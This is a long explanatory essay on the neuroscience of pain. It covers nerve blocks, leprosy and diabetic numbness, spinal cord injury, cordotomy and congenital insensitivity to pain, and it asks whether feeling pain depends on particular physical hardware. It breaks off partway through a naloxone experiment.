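# Pain after nerve damage, and whether feeling pain depends on particular hardware

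## Injury, nerve signal and felt pain: the terms and the question

Pain is the unpleasant experience that normally accompanies damage to the body, but a fault in the nervous system can let either occur without the other. Someone who has lost all feeling in a hand can lean it on a hot stove and notice the burn only from the smell. After a hand is amputated, a person may feel burning pain in the missing fingers, which doctors call phantom limb pain.

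Such cases matter to doctors because people who cannot feel a burn do not pull away from the stove. They also matter to a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers hold that pain depends on the particular physical parts of a nervous system, its hardware. Others hold that it depends on the pattern of processing those parts carry out, its programming, which quite different parts might also carry out. How a numb or missing hand bears on that dispute depends on where the route from skin to brain has failed.

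### The route of a burn

The route starts with nociceptors, sensory nerve cells that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue. *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Pain* (Basbaum, Bautista and colleagues, 2009) reports that people begin to feel heat as painful at about 43 °C, and that most heat-sensitive nerve cells grown in a dish begin to respond at the same temperature. The match is partly due to TRPV1, a channel in the cell's membrane that opens at roughly 43 °C and also in response to capsaicin, the hot ingredient of chili peppers. TRPV1 cannot be the only heat sensor, since mice bred without it still react to some painful heat. When such channels open, charged particles flow in and the cell's voltage shifts. If the shift is large enough, voltage-gated sodium channels turn it into a nerve impulse. *Chronic pain in the elderly* lists three of these sodium channels, Nav1.7, Nav1.8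 and Nav1.9.

The impulse then travels along one of two kinds of fiber. A-delta fibers have a thin coat of myelin, a fatty insulator, and conduct at 3 to 30 metres per second. C fibers have no myelin and conduct at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, according to *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting*. Over a metre of nerve, an A-delta signal therefore takes at most a third of a second, and a C-fiber signal takes between half a second and two seconds. This is why a burned finger often hurts twice, first with a sharp prick that is easy to locate and then with a duller, spreading burn. As confirmation, Basbaum and colleagues cite the finding that when pressure on a nerve stops its myelinated fibers from conducting, the first pain disappears and the second remains.

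*"First pain" in humans* reports that brief heat excited volunteers' C fibers, with no sign of A-delta activity, but caused no clear pain. It would therefore be a mistake to equate a C-fiber signal with second pain. In ordinary life an A-delta signal always comes before second pain, and the paper suggests that C fibers alone must fire for longer, or over a wider area, before anything hurts.

Both kinds of fiber belong to cells whose bodies sit in the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters of nerve cells beside the spine. The cell bodies for the face sit in the trigeminal ganglion, in the skull. Each cell has a single stalk that splits into two branches, one running out to the skin and the other in to the spinal cord, so one cell spans the distance from fingertip to cord. The inner branch enters the cord through a dorsal root and ends in the dorsal horn, a layered region of gray matter toward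 the back of the cord. There it releases glutamate and other chemical messengers across the first synapse, the junction with the next nerve cell.

Some of the signal triggers responses from the spinal cord without going up to the brain. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how dorsal horn cells pass the signal to motor nerve cells in the same stretch of cord, which make the hand pull away. Dorsal horn cells also pass it to nerve cells that drive automatic responses, such as a rise in blood pressure. The brain can strengthen or suppress all of these responses.

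The rest of the signal crosses to the opposite side of the cord and climbs toward the brain, much of it in the spinothalamic tract, a bundle of fibers in the front and side of the cord. *The human spinothalamic tract* (Allam, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signal usually crosses within two segments of where it entered, though at chest level it can take up to six. The tract ends in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and from there the signal spreads to several areas of the cortex. Another branch runs through the brainstem to the amygdala, a region involved in aversion. Cells in the midbrain and lower brainstem also send fibers back down to the dorsal horn, where they can turn the incoming signal up or down, so two identical burns can send different signals to the brain.

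Sources differ on the last step. Galdino, Veras and dos Anjos-Garcia (2024), in *The Role of the Thalamus in Nociception*, write as though the primary somatosensory cortex, the brain's map of the body surface, receives the signal and interprets it as pain. Basbaum and colleagues say that no single brain area is essential and that pain results from activity in a distributed group of structures. The second account fits better with the effects of surgery on the cortex, as the cingulotomy results below suggest.

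The route can fail at any of these points:

| Point on the route | What happens there | What can block or damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve ending | Heat opens channels and starts an impulse | Local anesthetic; an inherited fault in sodium channels |
| Peripheral nerve | A-delta and C fibers carry the impulse toward the cord | A cut, disease, prolonged pressure |
| Dorsal root | The fibers enter the cord | An injury that tears the root away |
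| First synapse, in the dorsal horn | The nociceptor passes the signal to a second cell | Morphine delivered to the spinal cord |
| Spinothalamic tract | The signal crosses over and climbs | Cordotomy, an operation that severs the tract |
| Thalamus | The signal fans out to the cortex | Stroke |
| Cortex | Several areas process the signal together | Stroke; surgery such as cingulotomy |

A break low on the pain pathway leaves the structures above it in place. After a clean cut, a nerve in the arm can no longer carry signals from a burned hand to the spinal cord, but the dorsal horn, the thalamus and the cortex are still active.

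### Pain and nociception

The standard definitions come from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). It defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", meaning stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to. It defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". In a note to the definition, the IASP adds that "pain and nociception are different phenomena" and that activity in sensory neurons alone is not enough to infer pain.

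That wording dates from 2020, though the separation is older. The association's 1979 definition already came with a note distinguishing activity in nociceptors and their pathways from pain, which it called "always a psychological state". But the 1979 definition ended by including experiences "described in terms of such damage", which, read literally, excludes babies, animals and anyone else who cannot describe an experience. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a 14-member task force replaced that clause. The task force's first draft called pain an experience "typically caused by" tissue injury, or one resembling such an experience. A public consultation drew 808 responses from 46 countries, with 41.7 percent satisfied with the draft and 41.5 percent dissatisfied. The task force went back to the looser "associated with", partly because many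 respondents thought the draft gave tissue injury too much weight. Neuropathic pain, which comes from damage or disease in the nervous system itself, can occur in a part of the body where the tissue is uninjured.

The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, said the 1979 wording confused what it is for someone to be in pain with how other people can tell. The two are easy to confuse in an amputee's case because the patient's word is the main evidence that the missing hand hurts. But the pain does not consist in reporting it, and it would continue if the patient said nothing.

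Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the new definition requires a connection between pain and tissue damage but then allows pain without one. Their objection works against the phrase "associated with", which is vague. It is weaker against "resembling", which only requires pain to feel like the pain of tissue damage, as when pain in a missing hand feels like the pain of a burned one. The definition doesn't mention nerves, brain regions or materials, so it leaves open whether feeling pain depends on particular hardware.

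UCSF gives two examples of nociception and pain occurring separately. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anesthesia, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure can climb, which is nociception without pain. A stroke that damages the brain's sensory pathways can cause lasting pain without nociception.

The anesthesia example is less certain than it looks. *The Consciousness of Pain* (Sgourdou, 2022) points out that general anesthetics also suppress movement and memory, so a patient who did feel something could neither show it at the time nor report it later. The patient most likely feels nothing, but this is an inference. The stroke patient is awake and can say that it hurts. This is pain without nociception, by definition, because no noxious stimulus is arriving. But nerve cells in the damaged pathway may still be firing, so the case does not show that pain can occur without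 a nerve signal, and it certainly does not show that pain can occur without a working brain.

### Sensation and unpleasantness

A pain has a location, a quality and an intensity. It might be a moderately strong burning in the left thumb, for example. It is also unpleasant. The 1979 note treats both the sensation and the unpleasantness as essential. It calls pain a sensation in some part of the body that is "also always unpleasant", and says that a pricking feeling that bothers no one should not count as pain. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* observes that people in pain rarely distinguish the sensation from its unpleasantness.

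The grounds for separating the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness come from brain anatomy. *The role of endogenous opioid neuropeptides in neurostimulation-driven analgesia* describes the usual scheme. Fibers that reach the lateral thalamus and continue to the somatosensory cortex and the insula convey where the stimulus is and how strong it is. Fibers that reach the medial thalamus and continue to the anterior cingulate cortex contribute the unpleasantness. The border is not clean, however. Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016), in *Disorders of Consciousness*, assign the rear of the insula to sensation and the front to emotion.

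Surgery provides stronger evidence than anatomical labels. In a cingulotomy, surgeons destroy tissue in the anterior cingulate cortex of patients with severe chronic pain. Sgourdou reports that these patients say they still feel the pain but do not mind it, much as some people on morphine do. If the 1979 note is right, the sensation they have left is not strictly pain, even though they still call it that.

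"The pain has gone" can mean that a person feels neither the sensation nor its unpleasantness, as when a numb hand is burned, or that only the unpleasantness has gone, as after cingulotomy. Anyone who claims that pain needs a certain part of the nervous system therefore has to specify whether that part is needed for the sensation, the unpleasantness or both.

### What damage can show

Much of what neurologists know about what each part of the nervous system does comes from seeing what people lose when that part fails. The simplest useful result is a dissociation, in which someone loses one ability but keeps another. In the experiment in *Aβ-CT Affective Touch*, researchers deliberately produced a dissociation in healthy volunteers by using a tourniquet to deprive nerve fibers of blood. After about 20 minutes, four of the five people in the analysis could no longer detect vibration, and the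 fifth detected it half the time. Their ability to detect heat barely changed, with thresholds shifting by less than 1 °C in four people and less than 2 °C in the other.

It is tempting to conclude that vibration and heat travel in different fibers. They do, but this result alone would not prove it. Vibration might just be the more fragile of two abilities that share the same fibers, in the way that reading fails before walking does as a room gets darker. To rule that out one needs the reverse case as well, somebody who keeps B and loses A. Two opposite dissociations make a double dissociation, and fragility cannot explain both halves of it. (The tourniquet experiment came close to finding one. The researchers left two further volunteers out of the analysis, and one of them had lost heat before vibration. One person is not much to go on.)

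Cordotomy takes away pain and the sense of temperature on the opposite side of the body. Allam and colleagues describe cases showing that patients can lose either one and keep the other, which early surgeons had thought impossible. The fibers for each must therefore be at least partly distinct, although researchers still disagree about how they are arranged in the tract.

The same operation also shows that a part of the nervous system may contribute to an ability even if the ability survives damage to that part. The spinothalamic tract carries crude touch and pressure, but patients keep their sense of touch after the operation because another pathway, the dorsal columns at the back of the cord, carries enough of the same information.

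Injury and pain also form a double dissociation, since each can occur without the other. The burn on the numb hand is an injury without pain, while the amputee feels burning pain in missing fingers without any present injury to them.

Losing the ability to feel pain after damage supports a narrower claim, that this person needed the damaged part to feel pain, given how they were wired at the time. Even this claim needs care. Pistoia and colleagues note that damage in one spot of the brain also disturbs connections between distant regions, so the lost ability may have depended on tissue some way from the wound. Brain scans don't settle whether a region is necessary for pain either, because a region can be active during pain without being needed for it. In IASP's *What about congenital insensitivity to pain?*, the pain scientist Lorimer Moseley repeats George Engel's caution that when a symptom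 stops after surgeons remove a body part, the symptom did not necessarily come from that part.

A part can also be necessary without being irreplaceable. Cutting the tract in a cordotomy relieves pain at first, but the relief tends to fade over a couple of years. Allam and colleagues cite estimates that between 33 and 73 percent of patients who have the operation on one side develop a new pain on the other. Other pathways apparently take over part of the tract's function. Signals may be traveling up through uncrossed fibers, chains of short nerve cells, or even the dorsal columns.

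None of this shows whether feeling pain depends on a particular material. A cut removes living tissue and the signal it was carrying at the same time, so we can't tell from the patient's numbness which loss mattered. A test to separate the two would have to keep the signal going while changing the material that carries it.

### The argument from the numb hand

One argument uses nerve damage to show that pain depends on particular hardware. If someone burns a hand whose nerve no longer works, the skin blisters as badly as anyone else's would from the same heat, but the person feels no pain. Their memory, language and beliefs about burns are unchanged, and the only thing missing is a working nerve. A local anesthetic has the same effect temporarily, removing feeling when it silences the nerve and letting it return when the drug wears off. The injury remains throughout, while the pain comes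 and goes with the activity of a particular piece of living tissue. On this argument, pain therefore requires the right hardware, and no pattern of processing could produce it in a system without that hardware.

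## When nerve damage takes away pain and the injury stays

An anesthetist can numb a hand for an afternoon by injecting a drug beside its nerve, and a disease can numb it permanently by killing the nerve. Damage to the spinal cord can numb a leg whose own nerves still work. These cases differ in how much of the route from skin to brain still works once the pain has gone, but the argument from the numb hand does not distinguish between them.

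### Local anesthetic

Local anesthetics such as lidocaine act on voltage-gated sodium channels, which turn a change in voltage into a nerve impulse. The drug must enter the nerve cell to reach them. According to *Lipid Emulsion for Local Anesthetic Systemic Toxicity*, the drug's uncharged form dissolves in fat and passes through the cell membrane. Inside, it picks up a hydrogen ion, becomes charged and binds to the channel. *Local Anesthetic-Induced Neurotoxicity* reports that the drug mainly works by changing the channel's shape, which inactivates it. The drug's positive charge also helps keep out sodium ions, which are positive too. Without sodium flowing in, the treated stretch of nerve can't start or transmit impulses. The block is reversible and lasts up to several hours with the longer-acting drugs and current injection techniques, according to *Amiodarone Provides Long-Lasting Local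 Anesthesia and Analgesia in Open-State Mouse Nociceptors*.

Suppose an anesthetist numbs the nerves at the wrist and a surgeon then cuts into the palm. The nociceptors in the palm still respond to the scalpel, but their impulses stop at the wrist, so the patient feels no pain.

The anesthetic removes the nerve's signal but leaves the nerve alive and in place, whereas a cut would have removed tissue too. So having the right living tissue is not enough for pain, because the tissue also has to be doing something. A defender of the numb-hand argument can accept this and still claim that only living tissue could do it, but the anesthetic is no evidence for that claim.

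According to *Lipid Emulsion*, the drug usually blocks the thin fibers for pain and temperature first, then the larger ones for touch and pressure, and last the largest ones, which serve muscle tone and posture. So a patient with a partial block can feel a surgeon press and tug without feeling pain. This order is roughly the reverse of the one under the tourniquet, where most volunteers lost vibration before heat, so the idea that some fibers are simply more fragile than others cannot explain both.

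A full block takes away movement, some control of blood pressure and the feeling of harmless touch as well as pain, according to *Coapplication of Lidocaine and Membrane-Impermeable Lidocaine Derivative QX-222 Produces Divergent Effects*. The same paper describes a way to avoid these other losses. QX-314, a relative of lidocaine, carries a permanent charge and so cannot cross a cell's membrane by itself. It can enter through the TRPV1 channel once capsaicin opens it, and outside the brain and spinal cord, only nociceptors have this channel. In animal experiments, the combination blocked only pain, where "pain" means behavior such as pulling a paw away.

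### Leprosy and diabetes

Leprosy and diabetes numb parts of the body as the anesthetic does, but slowly and permanently. Leprosy bacteria invade nerves, especially where the nerves run close to the skin in cooler parts of the body, and the infection and the immune response kill the fibers. In diabetes, years of high blood sugar damage the longest fibers first, so the numbness usually begins in the toes and spreads upward. In both diseases, the spinal cord and brain can still process pain, and the skin, muscle and bone of the numb part remain as easy to injure as before.

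In leprosy, much of the damage to fingers and toes comes from burns, cuts and infections that the patient doesn't feel, although people long supposed that the disease itself made the digits waste away. This is why the surgeon Paul Brand tried to build electronic warning devices for his leprosy patients. The harm can start with a minor injury. Most people shift their weight when a shoe rubs, or limp for a day on a sore heel, and hardly notice doing it. Someone with a numb foot keeps walking on a blister until it becomes an ulcer. Infected foot ulcers are a common cause of amputation in people with diabetes.

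Bones and joints are damaged in the same way. In a Charcot foot, small fractures and dislocations build up while the person keeps walking, and the arch can collapse. The foot is often swollen, red and hot, which shows that the tissue is reacting to damage. Patients may feel some discomfort, but far less than the X-ray would suggest.

It is hard to tell how much of the injury in these diseases comes from missing pain. Diabetes also narrows blood vessels, and nerve damage dries the skin and weakens the small muscles of the foot, all of which contribute to foot ulcers. A case in *Once Burnt, Twice Burnt* shows the effect of losing the nerve supply more clearly. Surgeons had rebuilt a patient's burned hand with a flap, a piece of living skin moved from elsewhere. The flap had no working nerve supply, and the patient accidentally burned the same place again. It lay along the little-finger edge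 of the hand, which people rest on surfaces without looking. The report compares the risk to that of a diabetic patient who arrives with an infected foot ulcer and no symptoms. The missing nerves may also do harm in a second way. There is some evidence that tissue without nerves heals poorly, so the surgeons cleaned and grafted the new burn early.

### Spinal cord injury

A person with a complete spinal cord injury has no feeling or voluntary movement below the damage. If the damage is in the neck or chest, the leg nerves and the part of the cord they enter survive. A burn on the foot can still excite nociceptors, and their fibers still pass the signal to other cells in the dorsal horn, but the signal cannot reach the brain.

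People with spinal cord injuries get hurt in much the same way as people with numb feet. *Preventable Burn Injury in a Person With Paraparesis Leading to Amputation* describes a person with weakened legs whose burn led to an amputation, and reports that 15 to 30 percent of people with long-standing cord injuries have pressure ulcers. Paralysis partly explains that figure, because a person who cannot feel a hard seat often cannot shift on it easily either.

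The legs may still respond to the stimulus. Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, tested 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. They fired one-millisecond laser pulses at the sole and the top of the foot and, in some participants, at a spot just below the knee. Electrodes over two lower-leg muscles recorded any twitch, and three seconds after each pulse a tone prompted the participant to rate the pain from 0 to 100.

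Six of the 15 had complete injuries, and all six reported no pain from the laser, although three of them had continuing pain below the injury from the damage itself. The uninjured participants gave average ratings of about 15. But the injured group showed reflexes far more often, responding to 16 to 21 percent of the pulses, against 2.5 to 4.3 percent for the uninjured. Between 70 and 77 percent of the injured group showed reflexes. Their reflexes came in two waves, one after about a quarter of a second and one after more than a second. Franz and colleagues estimated the speed of the signals by comparing pulses at the knee with pulses at the foot. The early wave matched the speed of A-delta fibers and the late wave matched that of C fibers, which carry first and second pain, respectively, in people with intact cords.

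The researchers chose laser strengths that seldom make an uninjured leg move, so the contrast between the groups doesn't mean healthy people lack the reflex. They also did not report the reflexes of the six people with complete injuries separately, but only nine of the 15 had incomplete injuries, so a rate of at least 70 percent means at least two of the six must have responded too.

A jerk of the leg after spinal cord injury is weak evidence of anything like pain. *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury* describes a fast withdrawal response in uninjured people that begins 50 to 70 milliseconds after a harmful stimulus to the skin. In people who have lost all voluntary movement below the injury, a slower response replaces it, and both weak and strong stimuli set it off. The movement isn't very useful for escape either, because the muscle that lifts the foot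 and the muscle that pushes it down contracted together in Franz and colleagues' injured participants.

Veterinarians rely on the same distinction with patients that cannot report what they feel. *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups* notes that a land mammal will pull back a pinched foot even when the spinal cord above is completely severed. The examiners instead took turning to look at the pinch as the sign that the animal was conscious of it.

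The person is not in pain. Their report cannot rule out that the isolated part of the cord feels the burn by itself, since the report comes from the other side of the break. The main reason to suspect this is the withdrawal, but after a cord injury, stimuli much weaker than a burn can produce the same withdrawal.

### When an unfelt injury raises blood pressure

A stimulus that a person cannot feel below a spinal cord injury may still drive their blood pressure dangerously high, which can be fatal. This can happen when the damage is at or above the sixth thoracic segment, which supplies the skin around the bottom of the breastbone. Doctors call this autonomic dysreflexia. Anthony Bowlby first observed it in 1890, according to *Cardiac dysfunctions following spinal cord injury*.

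*Prediction of Lower Urinary Tract, Sexual, and Bowel Function, and Autonomic Dysreflexia* describes the sequence. Sensory fibers carry the signal into the cord below the injury, where it excites sympathetic nerve cells that narrow blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Sensors in the aorta and the carotid arteries detect the rise. The brainstem responds by slowing the heart and widening the vessels it can still reach, but its signals to relax the vessels below the injury are blocked. The person flushes and sweats above the injury while the skin below it turns pale and cold, and the pressure can stay high as long as the stimulus lasts.

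*Acute Pulmonary Oedema and Hypercapnic Respiratory Failure* reports that estimates of how many people with high injuries have had such an episode range from 48 to 91 percent, partly because doctors apply different criteria. The usual cause is an overfull bladder, but *Pharmacologic and Acute Management of Spinal Cord Injury in Adults and Children* also lists skin damage and fractures, and warns that episodes can lead to seizures and stroke. An episode caused by a broken leg counts as nociception, but not every episode does, because some triggers don't harm tissue.

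*Are urological procedures in tetraplegic patients safely performed without anesthesia?* (Vaidyanathan, Soni and colleagues, 2012) describes patients with paralysis of all four limbs who had bladder stones broken up by laser. A 49-year-old man with a complete spinal cord injury low in the neck declined anesthesia, and his blood pressure rose from 150/80 to 220/120 as soon as the doctors examined his bladder. The only pain in the account is a headache. Another man was sedated but had no spinal anesthetic. His blood pressure reached 210/110, and the lining of his bladder bled so badly that the surgeons stopped.

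Both men had the same operation on other occasions with local anesthetic injected into the fluid around the lower spinal cord, and their blood pressure stayed stable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that each patient acted as his own control. The comparison is fair evidence that the anesthetic prevents the danger, but it is less decisive about the mechanism, because a spinal anesthetic can also block the sympathetic fibers that raise blood pressure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite a patient with a severed cord whose pressure stayed steady during bladder surgery after doctors injected an opioid near the cord. The doctors thought the opioid had blocked the nociceptive reflexes inside the cord. This single case suggests that the incoming signal causes the rise in blood pressure.

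The same paper describes a 45-year-old man with tetraplegia who had surgery for pressure sores under local anesthetic, had a dysreflexic episode with bleeding in the brain, and died nine days later.

This is the clearest case of nociception without pain. Blood pressure can also rise in a patient under general anesthesia, but that patient might conceivably feel something and forget it. The man who declined anesthesia was awake and could say what hurt. *Obstructive sleep apnoea triggering autonomic dysreflexia* notes that an episode can be silent, so sometimes there is not even a headache. A signal from damaged tissue can thus enter the central nervous system, pass from cell to cell and alter circulation throughout the body while the person feels nothing.

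### Cordotomy

Cordotomy deliberately interrupts the pain pathway at the spinothalamic tract. Surgeons use it mostly for one-sided cancer pain that opioids no longer control. The tract's fibers have crossed to the opposite side of the spinal cord by the time they reach the neck, so a surgeon treating pain in the right side of the chest destroys the tract on the left.

In the modern version, the surgeon passes a needle between the top two vertebrae and an electrode through the needle into the front and side of the spinal cord. Dagistan, Bahcivan and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of CT-Guided Cordotomy on Severe Cancer Pain*, describe how they check the electrode's position. They first apply a weak current at 100 pulses a second. If the electrode is in the tract, the patient feels tingling or warmth in the painful part of the body. They then apply a current with slower pulses, which makes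 the muscles twitch if the electrode is too close to the fibers for movement. Finally, they heat the tip to 80 °C for 10, 20 and 30 seconds in turn, testing the patient's strength and response to a pinprick after each burst. The operation leaves the tumor in place. When it succeeds, it also spares movement and touch, according to *Awake Percutaneous Cervical Cordotomy in Patients With Cancer*.

The early drops in pain are large. Among Dagistan and colleagues' 21 patients, average pain fell from 9.95 out of 10 to 0.90 a month later. *Percutaneous cervical cordotomy for cancer-related pain* (Poolman, Makin and colleagues, 2020) reports that average pain fell from 6 to 2 and worst pain from 9 to 3 in a British register of 159 operations. The median reduction in patients' opioid doses was 50 percent, but this is weaker evidence of pain relief because the hospitals' policy was to cut the dose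 by up to half around the time of the operation.

Neither series had a comparison group, but the randomized trial in *Minimally Invasive Cordotomy for Refractory Cancer Pain* (Viswanathan, Vedantam and colleagues, 2019) did. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, pain fell by more than a third in six of the seven patients who had the operation, and none of the nine who continued with palliative care alone improved. The investigators note that surgery for pain can have a large placebo effect, and they proposed a further trial with sham operations. Still, a placebo effect would not easily explain why patients stop feeling a pinprick on one side of the body.

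How long the relief lasts is harder to establish, because most of the patients are dying. In the British register, median follow-up was nine days and median survival was 1.3 months. Sola and Pulido (2022), in *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain*, advise against destructive operations for people expected to live less than three months. By that criterion, many of these patients should not have had surgery.

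The longer-term evidence comes from people without cancer and is mixed. Basbaum (2022), in *History of Spinal Cord "Pain" Pathways Including the Pathways Not Taken*, cites a series in which relief fell to 20 percent within a year, even though autopsies confirmed that the surgeons had cut in the right place. He writes that pain "almost always returns". This claim is too strong if Jack and Lloyd, in *Long-term efficacy of surgical cordotomy in intractable non-malignant pain*, are right that about 40 percent of such patients get prolonged and worthwhile relief. *Four-decade maintenance of analgesia with percutaneous cordotomy* (2012) describes relief that lasted forty years. Still, pain returns often enough to need an explanation.

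Part of the explanation is that signals travel around the cut. For his doctoral research, Basbaum cut halfway through the spinal cords of rats on the left side, then halfway through on the right side several segments lower, so no long fiber could run straight up either side past both cuts. The rats could not respond with their limbs, but they still moved their heads to switch off a harmful stimulus to the hind paw. Chains of short nerve cells that cross from side to side could have carried the signal between the cuts. Karplus and Kreidl had already found the same thing in cats. The head movements show that the signal got past both cuts and could guide what the rats did, but they are less direct evidence that the rats felt pain.

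The cut may also change how the rest of the cord works. Basbaum describes experiments in which a first cut halfway through the cord abolished pain on the opposite side and a second cut brought it back. If the first cut had only interrupted the tract, the second should not have restored the pain. The neurologist Derek Denny-Brown proposed that the first cut had engaged pain-suppressing signals from the brainstem and that the second removed them. Basbaum also quotes the neurologist Peter Nathan on a small number of cordotomy patients who felt nothing where a painful stimulus was applied but felt a sensation in another part of the body that had a normal nerve supply.

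Sola and Pulido report that up to 20 percent of patients develop a new pain about two years after the operation, called deafferentation pain, which is caused by the loss of input itself. New pain can also appear on the opposite side of the body. This happened in three of Dagistan and colleagues' 21 patients and cleared within a month. *Open Anterolateral Cordotomy for Cancer Pain* reports only one case, or 3 percent, in a small sample. Both rates are well below the older estimates of 33 to 73 percent, although a month is too short to detect pain that starts late.

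Basbaum concludes that activity in the tract is enough to produce pain in someone whose brain is working, but that pain does not require it. This is awkward for the argument from the numb hand, because the tract is the most obvious candidate in the spinal cord for hardware necessary for pain, and some people feel pain again after losing it.

### What the numb cases establish

The cases above show that injury is not sufficient for pain, and how much of the body's response to injury can occur without it. With a nerve block at the wrist, the nociceptors still fire. After a complete cord injury, cells in the spinal cord also process the signal, the leg may jerk and blood pressure may rise. After a successful cordotomy, the signal can cause all of these responses and also begin to travel up the tract. If any of these responses were enough for a person to feel pain, at least one of these patients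 would feel pain from the injury.

In all these people, damage or a drug outside the brain stopped a signal from reaching it, which limits what their losses can show about hardware. The man whose blood pressure rose to 220 during a bladder operation felt nothing from his bladder, but his headache hurt. He had lost one source of pain but could still feel pain, so his case cannot show what a brain must be made of, or what it must do, for anything to hurt.

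## People born unable to feel pain

A very few people have never felt pain from an injury to any part of the body. Doctors call this congenital insensitivity to pain, a name that covers a group of inherited conditions. Someone with a numb hand or a severed spinal cord, by contrast, has usually felt pain before and can still feel it elsewhere. People born unable to feel pain let researchers ask whether a brain that has grown up without pain can produce it once a signal gets through.

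### Growing up without pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals without feeling pain. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him. They then studied six children aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had never felt pain.

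All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The older children had worked out which events are supposed to hurt, and they acted hurt after football tackles, but none of them knew what pain felt like.

Injuries like these can lead to repeated surgery. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of 35 patients with a form of the condition that also prevents sweating. The patients had 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013, an average of about ten each.

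Cox and colleagues squeezed the children's Achilles tendons, pressed a thumbnail hard into their fingertips and drew blood. The children felt all of this but called none of it painful or unpleasant. They could also feel touch, tickle and the position of their limbs, and they could tell hot food from cold, although two had scalded themselves painlessly when younger. Their loss of sensation was far more selective than that caused by a full nerve block. It was closer to the effect of QX-314 and capsaicin in animals, which silence only the nociceptors.

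### The faults behind it

The form that prevents sweating comes from faults in the gene NTRK1. In an embryo, nociceptors need a chemical called nerve growth factor to develop and survive, and NTRK1 carries the instructions for TrkA, the receptor for that chemical. Without working TrkA, a person grows up with few or no C and A-delta fibers. The nerves that control the sweat glands also depend on nerve growth factor, so people with this form overheat easily.

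Another gene, PRDM12, regulates other genes, including the one for TrkA, while nociceptors are forming. Skin samples from people with two faulty copies of PRDM12 had no nerve endings in the outer layer. Landy and colleagues, cited by Mckenzie and colleagues, found that deleting the gene in mouse embryos impaired nociception, but deleting it in adult nociceptors left most pain responses intact. So PRDM12 seems to matter more for forming nociceptors than for how they work afterward, although other experiments in adult mice did find changes in behavior.

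*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with this form. They have normal intelligence and feel touch, itch, tickle and painful emotions. They can also tell that spicy food is "hot", which is a little surprising because capsaicin acts on a channel typical of nociceptors. Some nociceptors in the mouth may survive, or the taste may reach the brain by another route.

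In other forms, nociceptors develop but do not work properly. Certain faults in the gene SCN11A make the sodium channel Nav1.9 overactive. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* explains that the constant shift in the cell's voltage prevents the cell from generating impulses, even though an overactive channel would be expected to cause more pain.

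The children Cox and colleagues studied had faults in SCN9A, the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.7. Each family had a different mutation that cut the protein short. To check that the shortened protein did not work, the researchers put normal and mutant versions of the gene into human kidney cells and measured the sodium current. Adjusted for cell size, the current peaked at about 373 picoamps per picofarad in cells with the normal gene. In cells with the mutant genes it reached only 5 or 6, little more than the background of 3. People with mutations that make Nav1.7 overactive get attacks of burning pain in their hands and feet when they are warm. This is good evidence that the channel itself affects pain.

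The children's condition was hard to classify because doctors define the terms differently. Some use "insensitivity to pain" for people with visibly damaged nerves and "indifference to pain" for people whose nerves look normal. By that rule the children had indifference, since nerve samples from two of them contained every type of fiber in normal numbers. Other doctors reserve "indifference" for people who feel pain but do not mind it, and these children did not feel it at all. Cox and colleagues chose the name "channelopathy-associated insensitivity to pain". A channelopathy is a disease of ion channels.

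In *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2019), Weisman and colleagues argue that the term "insensitivity to pain" confuses pain with nociception, and they propose "congenital nociceptor deficiency" instead. They have a point, because these people demonstrably lack a normal response to harmful stimuli, but whether they are incapable of pain is a separate question. The new name fits the NTRK1 and PRDM12 forms well. It fits the SCN9A form less well if the nociceptors are present and firing, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

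### A woman who felt heat on naloxone

After SCN9A's role was discovered, researchers hoped that drugs that block Nav1.7 would relieve pain as completely as losing the gene does, but potent blockers turned out to be weak painkillers. In *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015) suspected that losing the gene did more than remove a channel.

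When researchers deleted Nav1.7 from the sensory nerve cells of mice, the activity of 194 other genes rose or fell by a factor of more than 1.5, compared with 17 genes in mice without Nav1.8. One of the genes that became more active carries the instructions for enkephalins, opioids that the body makes itself. The amount of one enkephalin in the dorsal horn more than doubled.

Sodium seems to link the loss of Nav1.7 to the increase in enkephalin. When the researchers used a drug to let extra sodium into normal sensory cells in a dish, the enkephalin gene became less active. When they blocked the cells' sodium channels with the poison tetrodotoxin, the gene became more active. A nociceptor without Nav1.7 would take in less sodium and so make more of its own painkiller. The blockade had to be nearly total to have this effect, which may help explain why ordinary doses of a Nav1.7 blocker do so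 little.

If opioids were suppressing the mice's pain, an opioid blocker should bring it back. The opioid blocker naloxone returned the mice's reactions to heat and pressure almost to normal. The same dose did not change the reactions of their normal littermates.

Minett and colleagues then tested a 39-year-old woman who had no working Nav1.7, along with three healthy people about her age. They tested everyone before any infusion, during a saline infusion and during an infusion of 12 mg of naloxone. The experimenter did not know which infusion was running.

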